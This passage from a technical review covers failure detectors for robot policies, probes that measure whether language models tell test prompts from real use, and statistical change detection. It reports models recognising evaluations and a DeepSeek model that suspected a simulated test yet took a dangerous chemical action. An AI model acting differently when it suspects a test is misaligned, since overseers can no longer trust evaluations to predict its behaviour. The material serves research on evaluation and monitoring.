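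In *VLA-Scope*, Zhu, Liu and Liu (2026) measured how often a robot fails when its scene has changed. They ran OpenVLA, an openly available VLA, on ten simulated tasks and changed the scene in seven ways, including the camera position, the lighting and the wording of the instruction. Of 1,400 runs in changed scenes, 751 succeeded and 649 failed. The failure rate was 77.5% after a camera change but 27.5% after a change in the layout of objects. A perfect detector of changed scenes that stopped the robot each time would have interrupted all 751 successful runs.

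Policies also fail often when the environment is unchanged. In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) ran three VLAs 500 times each on the standard tasks of LIBERO-10, a simulated benchmark of long household tasks. The policies failed in 18.6%, 38.6% and 46.2% of runs. The starting scenes were ordinary, but some robots may have made mistakes that led them into unfamiliar states before they failed.

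Zhu and colleagues built a separate classifier for each question. The first uses the opening image and instruction to detect whether the scene has changed. It had an AUROC of 0.945 on tasks left out of its training, but it had trained on labelled examples of all seven kinds of change. A method that used no such examples and measured only the distance to the nearest normal scene scored 0.818. That score is probably a better guide to how well the system would detect an unanticipated change.

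The other classifier was trained on the outcomes of runs in changed scenes. It predicts failure from the robot's commands so far, the VLA's activations and the kind of change. Its AUROC was 0.685 after 10 actions and 0.850 after 60. A version that received only the kind of change scored 0.674 after 60 actions, so the kind of change alone is a fairly weak predictor of whether a particular run will fail.

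In normal operation, the system calculates a failure risk only if the opening scene looks changed, so by design it does not cover failures in ordinary scenes. It also missed 216 of the 1,400 changed scenes, and 45 of those 216 runs failed.

A robot that stops at the first alarm would abandon about half of the runs that would otherwise succeed, and it would abandon far fewer if it waited to see whether the risk stayed high. After 60 actions, the risk had crossed the threshold at least once in 50.7% of successful runs, but was above it at that point in only 12.5%.

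### Distance from the training data and disagreement between plans

*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) combines a measure of unfamiliarity with a measure of erratic planning. Neither needs examples of failure, and both use a vision-language-action model (VLA) fine-tuned, or trained further, on the tasks at hand.

The measure of unfamiliarity uses the features in the network's last layer, just before it turns them into actions. The VLA plans several actions at a time, called a chunk, and each position *i* in the chunk has its own list of features *f*ᵢ. After fine-tuning, the researchers run the training data through the network once and record the mean *μ*ᵢ and covariance *Σ*ᵢ of the features at each position. During use, the score is

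distance = max over *i* of (*f*ᵢ − *μ*ᵢ)ᵀ *Σ*ᵢ⁻¹ (*f*ᵢ − *μ*ᵢ)

This is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which counts a deviation more heavily in directions where the training data vary little. Many vision-language-action models (VLAs) generate actions from random noise, which also changes the features. The researchers therefore calculate the features from the same fixed noise every time, so that differences come from the observation.

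The measure of erratic planning uses the overlap between chunks. A robot typically carries out only the first few actions of a chunk before the VLA plans again, so the end of the old plan covers the same moments as the start of the new one. For each of the three directions in space, the disagreement is

average |old position − new position| / range of the new plan

Suppose the old plan puts the gripper at 10, 12 and 14 cm over the next three steps, and the new plan puts it at 10, 11 and 12 cm. The score is the average difference, 1 cm, divided by the 2 cm the new plan covers, which gives 0.5. In a delicate movement that covers 0.5 cm, the same difference gives a score of 2. A robot may change its plan once for good reason, so the researchers smooth the score by giving each new value a weight of 0.1 and the running score a weight of 0.9.

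VLA-FAIL uses calibration runs to set a threshold for each of its two scores, and raises an alarm if either reaches its threshold. Computing the scores adds 1 to 3 milliseconds to a planning time of 77 to 136 milliseconds.

Seligmann and colleagues tested the system on six real tasks and on LIBERO-Plus, a simulated benchmark with altered scenes. They measured how well its alarms matched task failures, using the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged runs that fail, recall is the true-positive rate, and a perfect detector scores 1. This area depends on how often the robot fails, so the results are not comparable with an AUROC.

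Neither measure was better on every task. With a VLA called π0.5, disagreement scored 0.95 and distance 0.73 on a real task with blocks, but on a task with a drawer they scored 0.62 and 0.69. On LIBERO-Plus, disagreement alone had a slightly higher average than the combination for both VLAs tested (0.96 against 0.94 for X-VLA, and 0.75 against 0.72 for π0.5). The main benefit of adding distance was faster detection, which only X-VLA showed. Its score on a measure of detection time that penalises missed failures fell from 0.27 to 0.18, while the score for π0.5 hardly changed.

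The distance measures departure from the fine-tuning data, but the tests score it as a predictor of failure. A high distance in an unfamiliar scene can therefore count against it if the robot succeeds. The researchers note that unfamiliar states need not lead to failure. They also list failures that both measures can miss, such as a robot confidently stopping or ignoring its instruction, because its features and plans can still look consistent.

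Distance becomes even less useful when the task is new to the detector. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, tested a Mahalanobis detector on OpenVLA. Its balanced accuracy was 0.670 on tasks it had data from and 0.513 on others, compared with 0.5 for guessing. This is probably because every run of a new task lies far from the recorded runs, whether it succeeds or not.

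### Reading progress from the activations

A monitor can also check whether the robot is making progress on its task. In *Progress Probes P^2*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe to estimate progress from the activations of π0.5. This probe runs while the robot works, whereas Akkaya and colleagues used probes only to study the robot hand's memory.

The training data are successful demonstrations, and the labels require no human work. At time *t* in a demonstration of length *T*, the share of the task still to do is

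*ζ* = 1 − *t*/*T*

The probe learns to predict *ζ* from the activations at a single moment. During use, the monitor compares this prediction *ζ̂* with the share that would remain in a successful run of average length *μ*:

score = *ζ̂* − (1 − *t*/*μ*)

If successful runs take 20 seconds on average, half the task should remain after 10 seconds. A probe reading of 0.8 at that point gives a score of 0.3, so the robot is behind schedule. The monitor raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold calibrated on demonstrations not used to train the probe.

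On six simulated tasks, the progress probe's highest score in each run separated failures from successes with an AUROC of 0.909. On tasks left out of the probe's training, the AUROC was 0.900. SAFE, a detector that also trains on failed runs, scored 0.930 and 0.896 respectively. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the probe had caught 19% of failures halfway through the run and 64% by the end.

Part of this performance may come from elapsed time. If a run is still going after 30 seconds and the probe outputs zero, as if the task were complete, the score is still 0 − (1 − 1.5) = 0.5. Failed runs last until time runs out, so their scores rise even if the activations contain no useful information. The comparison did not include a simple time limit as a baseline, which would show how much the probe adds.

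Bhardwaj and colleagues also ran 120 trials on a real robot arm and scored the monitor at each moment of each run. They report an average AUROC of 0.78, the highest of all the methods. But the plain mean of the monitor's six task scores is 0.72, slightly below the 0.76 of a detector that estimates how unusual the same activations are.

### Training a probe on the moments before failure

In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a larger probe, VLA-TuG, to predict failures. This recurrent network takes the VLA's averaged activations at each planning step and outputs a failure score. A separate output predicts the kind of failure, such as a missed grasp.

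This approach needs failed runs, each labelled with when it went wrong. The researchers used Gemini, a commercial AI model, to mark the earliest point in each video where the mistake that caused the failure became apparent, at a cost of about one cent per failure. They then trained the probe to give a high score at every step up to that point and discarded the later steps, so that it could not just learn to recognise a task that had already gone wrong.

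Ma and colleagues object to labelling normal early steps as failures, because it blurs the boundary the detector has to learn. They generate rough labels from unusual actions and disagreement between plans, then have people mark the exact moments of failure in the most uncertain runs. In VLA-TuG, Podolinsky and colleagues do label those early steps as failures, and this worked better than labelling only the last 2.4 seconds before the failure. They want the earliest useful warning, whereas Ma and colleagues want to locate the start of a failure. Labelling early steps may help with early warning because the detector can learn which scenes the policy tends to get wrong, even before the policy has made a mistake.

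Podolinsky and colleagues scored each alarm by plotting the share of failures caught in time against the false-positive rate and measuring the area under the curve up to a rate of 40%. A random alarm would score at most about 20 out of 100. On a simulated benchmark called LIBERO-X, VLA-TuG scored 39.0 when the test involved a type of skill missing from the probe's training, compared with 30.1 for the recurrent version of SAFE. On new tasks with familiar skills, both scored about 40. On unseen tasks with a real robot, they scored 25.8 and 25.1, not far above chance.

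"Unseen" tasks here are those left out of the probe's training data. The VLA on the real robot had trained on demonstrations of all eight tasks, including the one each test left out. These results show how well a probe transfers to tasks it has no data from, but are weaker evidence about environments new to the policy.

### Error limits on unseen tasks

Podolinsky and colleagues set limits on both false alarms and missed failures with a procedure called Learn-then-Test:

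1. The engineer chooses the highest acceptable share of successful runs with a false alarm, and the lowest acceptable share of failures caught in time.
2. For each candidate threshold, the procedure counts the false alarms and the timely alarms in labelled calibration runs.
3. A statistical test checks whether counts that good could easily have come from a threshold that violates either limit.
4. The procedure picks the threshold that catches the most failures in time from those that pass. If none passes, it gives no threshold.

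Under the method's assumptions, the chosen threshold meets both limits with at least 90% confidence on new runs of the same kind as the calibration runs. With 80 successful calibration runs, a threshold passes the test only if it raises an alarm in at most six of them (7.5%), even though the false-alarm limit is 20%.

The researchers compared this joint calibration with two conformal methods, which limit only false alarms. One uses a constant threshold based on the highest score in each successful run, and the other uses one that varies over time. They ran the experiment 14 times with different training data or held-out tasks. The table gives the share of these experiments in which the false-alarm limit held on unseen tasks.

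| False-alarm limit | Runs with a jointly calibrated threshold | Joint calibration | Constant conformal | Time-varying conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 of 14 | none | 50% | 36% |
| 15% | 7 of 14 | 86% | 14% | 29% |
| 20% | 7 of 14 | 71% | 21% | 21% |
| 30% | 7 of 14 | 86% | 0% | 7% |
| 50% | 10 of 14 | 40% | 0% | 0% |

The paper's main result is that the limits held in up to 86% of runs, compared with at most 21% for the baselines. The 86% comes from the seven runs in which joint calibration produced a threshold; the limits held in six of them. The 21% matches the constant conformal threshold at limits of 15% and above, but the time-varying threshold reached 29%. Both did better still at a limit of 10%, where joint calibration never produced a threshold.

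Much of joint calibration's advantage comes from its conservative thresholds. With the false-positive limit set at 15%, they had an average false-positive rate of 5.3% on familiar tasks, so the rate could nearly triple before exceeding the limit. The constant conformal threshold had a rate of 14.2%. Because the jointly calibrated thresholds are conservative, they also caught fewer failures in time on unseen tasks, 27% compared with 51% for the constant threshold, which raised more false alarms.

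The guarantee on caught failures is weak at that setting. It requires timely alarms in at least 15% of failures and false alarms in at most 15% of successes, and an alarm that went off at random in 15% of runs would meet both requirements. At a false-alarm limit of 30%, the guaranteed detection rate was a more useful 45%, but on unseen tasks that guarantee held in only 57% of the runs with a threshold.

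It is still useful when a method returns no threshold, because the engineer learns before deployment that the probe can't support the requested limits. No method guarantees its limits on unseen tasks, since the calibration runs come from other tasks. The 14 runs also cover only ten different sets of unseen tasks, so the percentages are rough.

### The parts built for monitoring

In all these systems, the representation exists for another purpose, such as predicting future images or choosing actions. Engineers build only the read-out for the alarm, which turns the representation into a score, and usually a threshold for that score.

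| System | Built for monitoring | Data behind the read-out | Scored on |
|---|---|---|---|
| World-model bound | A rule that compares four predictions | None beyond the world model's own training | Change in the environment |
| VLA-Scope, scene classifier | A linear classifier | Labelled normal and changed scenes | Departure |
| VLA-Scope, risk classifier | A linear classifier | Outcomes of runs in changed scenes | Failure |
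| VLA-FAIL | Feature statistics, a plan comparison and two thresholds | Fine-tuning data and calibration runs | Failure |
| Progress probe | A linear probe and a threshold | Successful demonstrations | Failure |
| VLA-TuG | A recurrent network and a threshold | Successes and labelled failures | Failure, before it happens |

The added parts are small. The progress probe has about 2,000 weights, and VLA-TuG has 6.6 million, about 0.2% of the size of the VLA. VLA-TuG trains in under seven seconds once the activations are available. Fast training is useful because engineers may have to refit the read-out each time they train the policy further, which can change what its activations mean.

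Training on robot actions makes the representation more useful, but much of the information is there before that training. Bhardwaj and colleagues trained the same kind of progress probe on the image-and-text model from which π0.5 was developed. That probe detected failures with an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.93 for the probe on π0.5.

An alarm that shares the agent's representation cannot detect a difference that the representation doesn't encode. Bhardwaj and colleagues suspect this happened when their robot poured coffee beans. Spilled beans occupy a tiny part of the image, and the progress probe's AUROC on this task was 0.26, well below chance. But when they trained the probe only on other tasks, it scored 0.84 on the coffee-bean runs. Both figures are uncertain because there were only 20 such runs, but the improvement suggests that the activations contained a usable signal that the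 first probe failed to extract.

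## Language models that represent the difference between tests and real use

Researchers also use probes, which the previous section described for robot policies, to check whether a language model's activations differ between prompts from tests and prompts from real users. A model's ability to tell the two apart is called evaluation awareness. The models in these studies have no component built to make this distinction. If a model behaves differently in tests, its test results are a poor guide to how it will behave in use.

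The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to ask the model. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 recent models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. They asked each model up to five questions per transcript and scored the transcript by the share of answers that pointed to a test. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. The first systematic study of this kind, by Needham and colleagues (2025), found values of up to 0.83.

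Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* that asking a model about tests may itself suggest a test to it. A probe avoids this problem because it uses only the activations that the prompt produces.

### Building a probe from pairs of prompts

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each layer of the network computes a long list of activations for every token. A linear probe is one direction in the space of these activations, and a prompt's score is its position along that direction. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built their probes as follows:

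1. They took 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in their framing. One version had wording such as "You are talking to a real user", and the other "You are talking to an AI evaluator".
2. They ran both versions through the model and recorded the activations *a* of the last token at each layer.
3. They averaged the differences between the real-user version *x*⁺ and the evaluator version *x*⁻, and scaled the result to length 1:

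*v* = (1/16) Σ [*a*(*x*ᵢ⁺) − *a*(*x*ᵢ⁻)]

*v̂* = *v* / ‖*v*‖

4. They scored each new prompt *x* by projecting its activations onto this direction:

*s*(*x*) = *a*(*x*)ᵀ *v̂*

The higher a prompt's score, the more it resembles the real-user versions rather than the evaluator versions. Suppose each token had only two activations and the average difference was (3, 4). Dividing this by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). A new prompt with activations (2, 1) scores 2.0 and one with (1, 0) scores 0.6, so the second looks more like a test.

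Nguyen and colleagues introduced this kind of measurement in 2025 with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a model with 70 billion adjustable weights. They used pairs of prompts that contained the same question, such as whether the model knew it was being evaluated, but different answers. They took the activations at the answer. To score a new prompt, they averaged the projections of all its tokens.

Their chosen probe had an AUROC of 0.816 on labelled prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset. Prompt length alone gave 0.584, and random directions gave 0.517. They had picked the best of 80 layers using the same prompts, so 0.816 is probably a little high. They also applied the probe to four datasets designed to test models for deception. It classified 37% of the prompts in one dataset as test-like, and 81%, 94% and 100% in the others.

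### Model size and training

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) later applied the method to 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*. They reported that the separation grew with model size as a power law. They measured separation as |AUROC − 0.5| at each model's best layer, which treats AUROCs of 0.2 and 0.8 as equal because reversing the score turns one into the other. This measure can't exceed 0.5, so a power law can describe its growth only over a limited range of model sizes.

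The researchers left out the Qwen models, which did not follow the trend, because they were concerned that Qwen's training data had included benchmark questions. In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5. The AUROC rose from 0.711 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.792 at 3 billion, fell to 0.690 at 7 billion and was 0.730 at 32 billion. In the Gemma 2 family, the AUROC fell steadily from 0.756 at 2 billion parameters to 0.586 at 27 billion.

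Manek found no sign that the models had memorised the test questions. They did poorly at completing the questions from their opening words, and they predicted their wording less well than that of similar questions. The evidence does not support a general rule that larger models separate the two kinds of prompt better. The two Gemma results do not directly contradict each other, because Chaudhary and colleagues tested the newer Gemma 3.

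A language model's training may matter more than its size for telling tests from real use. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 37 open models to classify chat transcripts. Within a model family, training to follow instructions raised the AUROC by 0.05 to 0.17, while a tenfold increase in size raised it by about 0.07. The best model had an AUROC of 0.714.

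In an August 2026 study, Heidari and colleagues found a similar effect inside the networks of six models from four families, with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They tested the probes on real user prompts from WildChat and on prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark. In every model, the probe for at least one layer had an AUROC above 0.7. Probes for other layers did much worse, and some in the Olmo3 models fell below chance. In Nemotron3-49B, the last token's activations separated the two sets of prompts only in the earliest layers.

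Olmo3's developers publish its weights from several stages of training, so Heidari and colleagues could check when the separation appeared. The base model already had it, before supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. Fine-tuning strengthened the separation, and later stages changed it little.

The direction of the probe also changed during fine-tuning. The cosine similarity between the base and fine-tuned versions' probe directions was 0.72 for the smaller Olmo3 model and 0.83 for the larger. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Among the fine-tuned and later versions, the similarity was at least 0.998. The base model probably learned the distinction from ordinary text, which contains both exam questions and conversations, and fine-tuning then reshaped it.

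### From format to context

A model could tell tests from real use by layout, for example because many tests are multiple-choice. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six models with 1 to 14 billion parameters to classify prompts and explain their answers. Another language model then sorted the explanations by the cue each one mentioned.

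In models below 5 billion parameters, over 90% of the stated reasons concerned the format or artificial details such as made-up website names. Near 12 billion parameters, this share fell to about 60%, and about 35% of the reasons came from reasoning about the purpose of the prompt or recalling a known benchmark. The study did not cover models above 14 billion parameters. A model's explanation may also differ from how it reached its answer.

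The researchers therefore estimated how much each token contributed to the choice between "Evaluation" and "Deployment". In Phi-3 Mini, the most influential 5% of tokens accounted for about 70% of the total effect, compared with about 45% in the larger Phi-3 Medium. This is consistent with the larger model relying less on a few telltale marks. However, the 300 prompts for this test were written to contain format cues and artificial details, so the test could not directly show how the models use context.

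### Style as an alternative explanation

Probes can make the same mistake. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, rewrote real user prompts as benchmark questions, for example by adding four answer options, and collected conversational prompts from a test dataset. Together with ordinary benchmark questions and user prompts, these made four groups in which the format no longer revealed the source. She trained one probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in the usual way, to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary user prompts, and another on all four groups. The table shows the share of each group that each probe classified as tests.

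| Prompts | Usual training | Training on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational prompts from a test dataset | 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary user prompts | 0% | 0% |
| User prompts rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe had learned to recognise the benchmark format. The second probe shows that the activations also contain information that separates the groups when format cannot. But this probe may have learned to recognise the datasets rather than testing, because all the conversational test prompts came from one dataset and the probe was tested on prompts from the same sources as its training prompts.

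Both probes also classified every prompt from AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections for testing safety, as real use. They had learned to separate particular examples of tests and user prompts, but did not recognize this other kind of test. Nguyen and colleagues' probe, by contrast, had flagged most prompts in three of their four deception datasets. The model, training pairs and datasets all differed, so it is unclear which explains the different results.

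Nayan and colleagues used Devbunova's four groups to measure how well models distinguish tests from real use when asked. The best AUROC on these groups was 0.622, and Gemma 2 9B Instruct scored 0.508, down from 0.676 on ordinary transcripts. In a separate experiment, they reworded prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, and a trained probe kept an AUROC of at least 0.98 even where the model's own answers fell below chance. Because the rewording preserved the meaning, the probe may have relied on differences in topic.

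Heidari and colleagues built their probe from pairs matched in style, length and topic, which makes it less likely that the probe's direction reflects format. But they tested it on MASK and WildChat prompts, which differ in all three respects, so a direction unrelated to testing could partly separate them.

Writing style matters for whole transcripts too. In *EvalDetectBench*, 11.25% of the variation in scores for real-use transcripts depended on which AI model wrote the replies. This share would be zero if the scores reflected only the difference between tests and real use. Every judge model rated the transcripts from Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use.

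### Suspicion of a test while controlling a robot

Outside researchers usually can't read the activations of commercial models, but they can sometimes read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Alt (2026) did this in *SayDo* for six models acting as robot controllers. The benchmark has eleven tasks in which a harmless-sounding instruction is dangerous because of something in the scene, such as an instruction to light a candle that is under a curtain.

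Each task comes in six settings. In four of them, the model gives a single answer: advice about an imagined robot, a reply as the robot, a reply based on an image, or a complete plan. The other two are closed-loop: the model issues one command at a time and sees the result, either in a text log or in camera images of a simulated arm. Across all six models, the share of episodes with a dangerous action rose from 14% for advice about an imagined robot to 47% with the simulated arm.

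Alt used a language model to search the tested models' visible reasoning for suspicion that they were being tested. Among hazardous episodes with visible reasoning, it found suspicion in 336 of 1,779 single-turn episodes (19%) and 61 of 983 closed-loop episodes (6%). The tested models rarely mentioned that the scene was simulated, although the camera images were not photorealistic.

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash accounted for 255 of the 397 episodes that showed suspicion. Claude Fable 5.2 showed none in 603 episodes, but only summaries of its reasoning were available. The two GPT models seldom returned any reasoning, so the results provide little evidence about them. Alt wrote the tasks to resemble ordinary work, which probably lowered the rates.

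The labels were fairly stable. A second classifier that defined suspicion more broadly found it in 16% of the episodes that both had labelled, compared with 13% for the original. DeepSeek wrote more reasoning in the simulator than in any single-turn setting, so shorter reasoning does not explain its lower closed-loop rate.

When DeepSeek gave advice about an imagined robot, its reasoning referred to a possible test in 80% of harmless episodes and 61% of hazardous ones, so the hazard was not the main trigger either. A prompt to imagine a robot may resemble a test whatever the scene contains.

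### What the model does with the information

Most of these studies label a prompt by its source rather than by how the model treated it. These can differ because a real user may paste an exam question, and a benchmark question may look like an ordinary request. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) therefore used a version of Qwen3.5-27B they had trained to add a symbol to its answer when it treated a prompt as a test. They then checked whether probes could predict the symbol from earlier activations.

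The researchers tested four probes built from contrasting prompts on four sets of prompts. Each probe's median AUROC was between 0.45 and 0.56, so none was reliably better than guessing. One reached 0.931 on a single benchmark, but there the first word of the prompt alone predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973. Probes trained on the model's written reasoning did somewhat better, with a best median of 0.661. These results may underrate all the probes, because the researchers built them on the original model and applied them to the altered one. The symbol is also only an indirect sign of how the model treated the prompt.

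Heidari and colleagues compared their probe's scores with what the models wrote in response to 1,000 MASK prompts. In every model, at least 93.9% of the answers contained no sign of evaluation awareness. The correlation between probe score and written awareness was below 0.19 at every layer. In four of the six models, the highest correlation was lower than one obtained with random directions. As with the Rubik's cube hand, decoding information from a network with a probe does not by itself show that the network uses it.

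A model's written suspicion that it is being tested does not prove that the suspicion affects its behaviour. In *SayDo*, DeepSeek acted dangerously in 24% of the episodes where it voiced suspicion and 39% of the others. But suspicion was most common in the single-turn settings, where DeepSeek was safer anyway. Even if suspicion had no effect within any setting, the mix of settings would produce dangerous-action rates of about 28% and 37%, which accounts for roughly two-thirds of the gap. In one episode, DeepSeek wrote in its reasoning that the scene was a simulated evaluation and that refusing might be correct, but then poured bleach into hydrochloric acid.

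### Why a test is not the same as an unfamiliar input

The probes in these studies separate two groups that researchers chose in advance, but an OOD detector also has to respond to inputs that belong to neither. A linear probe places every prompt on a scale between "test" and "real use", even a prompt unlike anything in either group. The cube-size probe on the robot hand had the same limitation.

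A test may also be very familiar to a model, because public benchmark questions circulate online and can enter its training data. In Singh and Chaudhary's study, a model cited its memory of a benchmark as the reason for suspecting a test, so the cue was familiarity. A real user may ask about a machine invented after the model was trained. A perfect probe for evaluation awareness would flag the familiar benchmark question and pass the unfamiliar request, while an OOD detector should do the reverse.

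## What detection and adaptation each assume

A policy with memory can use sensor readings to estimate which training world it is in and act on that estimate. A detector running beside it can use the same readings to check whether they fit any of the training worlds. Both calculations can be correct even when the estimate strongly favors one training world and the detector finds that the readings fit none of them.

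### How a memory comes to estimate conditions

Suppose a robot trains on three simulated floors, where its feet slip by an average of 1 mm, 2 mm and 3 mm per step, respectively. On each floor, individual slips vary around the average with a standard deviation of 1 mm. Each training run uses one floor, picked at random, and the robot's network receives no label identifying the floor.

Of the runs that begin with a 3 mm slip, 57% take place on the 3 mm floor, 35% on the 2 mm floor and 8% on the 1 mm floor. A network trained to predict the next slip with the least squared error will therefore output the average for those runs, about 2.5 mm. Bayes' rule gives the same percentages:

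P(floor | history) ∝ P(floor) · P(history | floor)

Here P(floor) is the share of training runs on that floor, and P(history | floor) is the probability of the slips so far on that floor.

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, make this argument for any memory trained across many worlds. The training runs occur in the proportions that Bayes' rule describes, so reducing the average error makes the network reproduce those proportions without anyone programming the rule into it. The memory needs to keep only what affects the prediction. For a coin with an unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely, that is the number of heads and tails so far. The best estimate of the chance of heads is then (heads + 1) / (tosses + 2).

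The argument applies to actions as well as predictions. A policy that earns the highest average reward over the training worlds has to act as if it had computed these probabilities, and to balance exploring its world against using what it has found. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) notes that LSTMs and transformers can reach the Bayesian solution for prediction in this way, without changing their weights.

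*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested the account on 14 small problems that could be solved exactly. In ten, an LSTM predicted the next item in a random sequence, and in the other four, it chose repeatedly between two slot machines with unknown payouts. The trained networks' predictions and winnings were almost identical to those of the exact Bayesian solution.

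Mikulik and colleagues also trained a network to translate the LSTM's memory into the counts and averages that the exact solution uses, and this preserved the outputs. Translating in the other direction worked less well on some problems. They suspect that the LSTM stores unnecessary detail, such as the order of the coin tosses.

These problems lasted 20 steps and came from the training distribution, so they were far simpler than walking. An agent can also behave almost perfectly without a Bayesian memory. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025) describes two kinds of agent that came close to the best possible return on a moving-cart task, although neither kind's recurrent layer matched the Bayesian estimate. An agent may not need the full estimate to act well, just as the Rubik's cube hand needed little information about mass.

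### When none of the training worlds is right

Ortega and colleagues assume that the real world is one of the training worlds. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) makes the same assumption and treats any mismatch in deployment as a separate source of error.

Now suppose the robot takes ten steps on a real floor where the average slip is 6 mm, and the slips it measures also average exactly 6 mm. The log-likelihood of a training floor with average slip *m* is then −½ · 10 · (6 − *m*)², leaving out a constant that is the same for all three floors. The measured average differs from *m* by *z* = (6 − *m*) / (1/√10) standard errors.

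| Training floor | Log-likelihood | *z* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 mm | −125 | 15.8 |
| 2 mm | −80 | 12.6 |
| 3 mm | −45 | 9.5 |

Bayesian inference uses only the differences between the log-likelihoods. The log-likelihood of the 3 mm floor is 35 higher than that of the 2 mm floor, so the odds in its favour are *e*³⁵ to 1, or more than a thousand trillion to one. The inference therefore assigns the 3 mm floor a probability of almost 1 and will keep predicting 3 mm slips however many 6 mm slips follow.

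A test of fit uses the distance itself. If the robot were on the 3 mm floor, ten slips would average 6 mm or more about once in 10²¹ attempts. The test therefore rejects the 3 mm floor, and the other two even more firmly.

Bayes' rule scales the three probabilities to add up to 100%, which removes the evidence that all three floors fit badly. High confidence also doesn't show that conditions are familiar. If the robot had really been on the 3 mm floor, ten slips averaging 3 mm would have given odds of only *e*⁵, or about 148 to 1, over the 2 mm floor. The robot's confidence in the 3 mm floor, measured in log-odds per step, grows seven times as fast on a floor it has no hypothesis for.

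A trained network may do better or worse than this exact calculation. Ortega and colleagues point out that when a combination of input and memory never occurred in training, the result depends on how the network generalises. The network might treat the 6 mm floor as a more slippery one and walk even more carefully, or its output might make no sense. The A1 robot that carried twice its heaviest training load shows that generalisation can work well, but the theory does not guarantee it. In *Learning to Infer* (2026), the guarantees for trained networks hold on average over the distribution of training tasks. The bounds for cases where every candidate model is wrong apply to a network that the researchers constructed for the proof.

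Adding a 6 mm floor to the training set would remove the problem in this example, just as wider training brought a 9 kg load within GRAM's training distribution.

### Alarms over harmless changes

The test of fit makes the opposite mistake when the change does not matter. If its gait can tolerate slips of 10 mm, the robot will walk safely on the 6 mm floor, but *z* is still 9.5, so the alarm goes off.

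With enough data, even a tiny difference becomes statistically significant. If the real floor differs from the simulated one by only 0.1 mm per step, *z* is 0.3 after ten steps but 10 after 10,000 steps, which take 200 seconds at fifty steps a second. No simulator matches the world exactly, so a test that keeps accumulating data will eventually report a difference on every real robot, and the engineer has to decide how large a difference should count.

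One option is to define that difference in terms of reward. Chen, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with an Abrupt Model Change*, keep a running total of how far the reward has fallen below its usual level. Written so that a fall makes the total rise, their rule is

*W*ₜ = max(0, *W*ₜ₋₁ + *μ* − *R*ₜ − *ησ*)

Here *R*ₜ is the latest reward, and *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the reward before any change. *η* sets how large a fall to tolerate. With a mean of 10, a standard deviation of 2 and *η* = 0.5, the total rises steadily only if the average reward falls by more than 1.

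A slippery floor that the policy handles well would then have little effect on the total. But the robot has to measure its reward during use, which may be impossible if the reward relied on privileged information. The evidence also builds only after performance drops, which may be too late for a robot about to fall.

### How long a good detector has to wait

Adding up small pieces of evidence is the idea behind CUSUM, which Nasvytis and colleagues combined with DEXTER. In its standard form, CUSUM compares two models of the dynamics, *T*₀ for before the change and *T*₁ for after it. Banerjee, Liu and How (2016), in *Quickest Change Detection Approach to Optimal Control in Markov Decision Processes*, apply it to an agent's states and actions:

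ℓₜ = log [ *T*₁(*s*ₜ | *s*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁) / *T*₀(*s*ₜ | *s*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁) ]

*W*ₜ = max(0, *W*ₜ₋₁ + ℓₜ)

The log-likelihood ratio ℓ is positive when the latest step fits the changed dynamics better and negative when it fits the old ones better. The alarm goes off when *W* exceeds a threshold. The logarithm is needed because a ratio of probabilities is never negative, so a sum of raw ratios would rise even in normal operation. The corresponding formulas in the 2023 paper by Chen and colleagues omit the logarithm.

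For a change from 3 mm slips to 6 mm slips, ℓ is 3 · (slip − 4.5). Suppose the robot records slips of 3.2 and 2.5 mm on the old floor, followed by 6.4, 5.8 and 6.1 mm on the new one. *W* stays at zero for the first two steps and then rises to 5.7, 9.6 and 14.4.

If the threshold is the natural logarithm of the desired mean number of steps between false alarms, false alarms will be at least that rare. For one false alarm per million steps, or one every five and a half hours at fifty steps a second, the threshold is ln(1,000,000) ≈ 13.8. The alarm in the example therefore goes off on the third step after the change.

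The average delay follows a simple law:

delay ≈ log(mean time between false alarms) / *I*

The information number *I* is the average of ℓ per step after the change. When the slips follow a bell curve, it equals (shift)² / (2 · standard deviation²).

| Shift in average slip | Information per step | Delay at one false alarm per million steps | Delay at one per billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 mm | 4.5 | 3 steps | 5 steps |
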